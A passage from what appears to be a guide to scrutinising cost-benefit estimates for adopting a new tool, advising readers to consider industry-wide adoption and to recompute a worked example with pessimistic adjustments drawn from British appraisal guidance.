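6. Ask who else has the tool. An estimate for one early adopter can reasonably hold prices and pay still for a year. An estimate for a whole industry cannot, because every firm in it will be bidding for the same clients and staff. Today's fees and salaries in a forecast for 2030 are the usual sign that nobody asked.

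7. Recalculate with worse inputs. If the author gives a single figure and no low case, the reader has to make one. The British guidance tells officials to begin by cutting the benefits of a digital project by 54% and raising its costs by 200%, then to soften both adjustments as they show that they have dealt with the risks. Before raises and price cuts, the firm in Case A gains $260,000. The starting adjustments turn that into a loss of $134,400. With the milder ones in the guidance's own example, 7% and 28.6%, the firm still gains $206,200.
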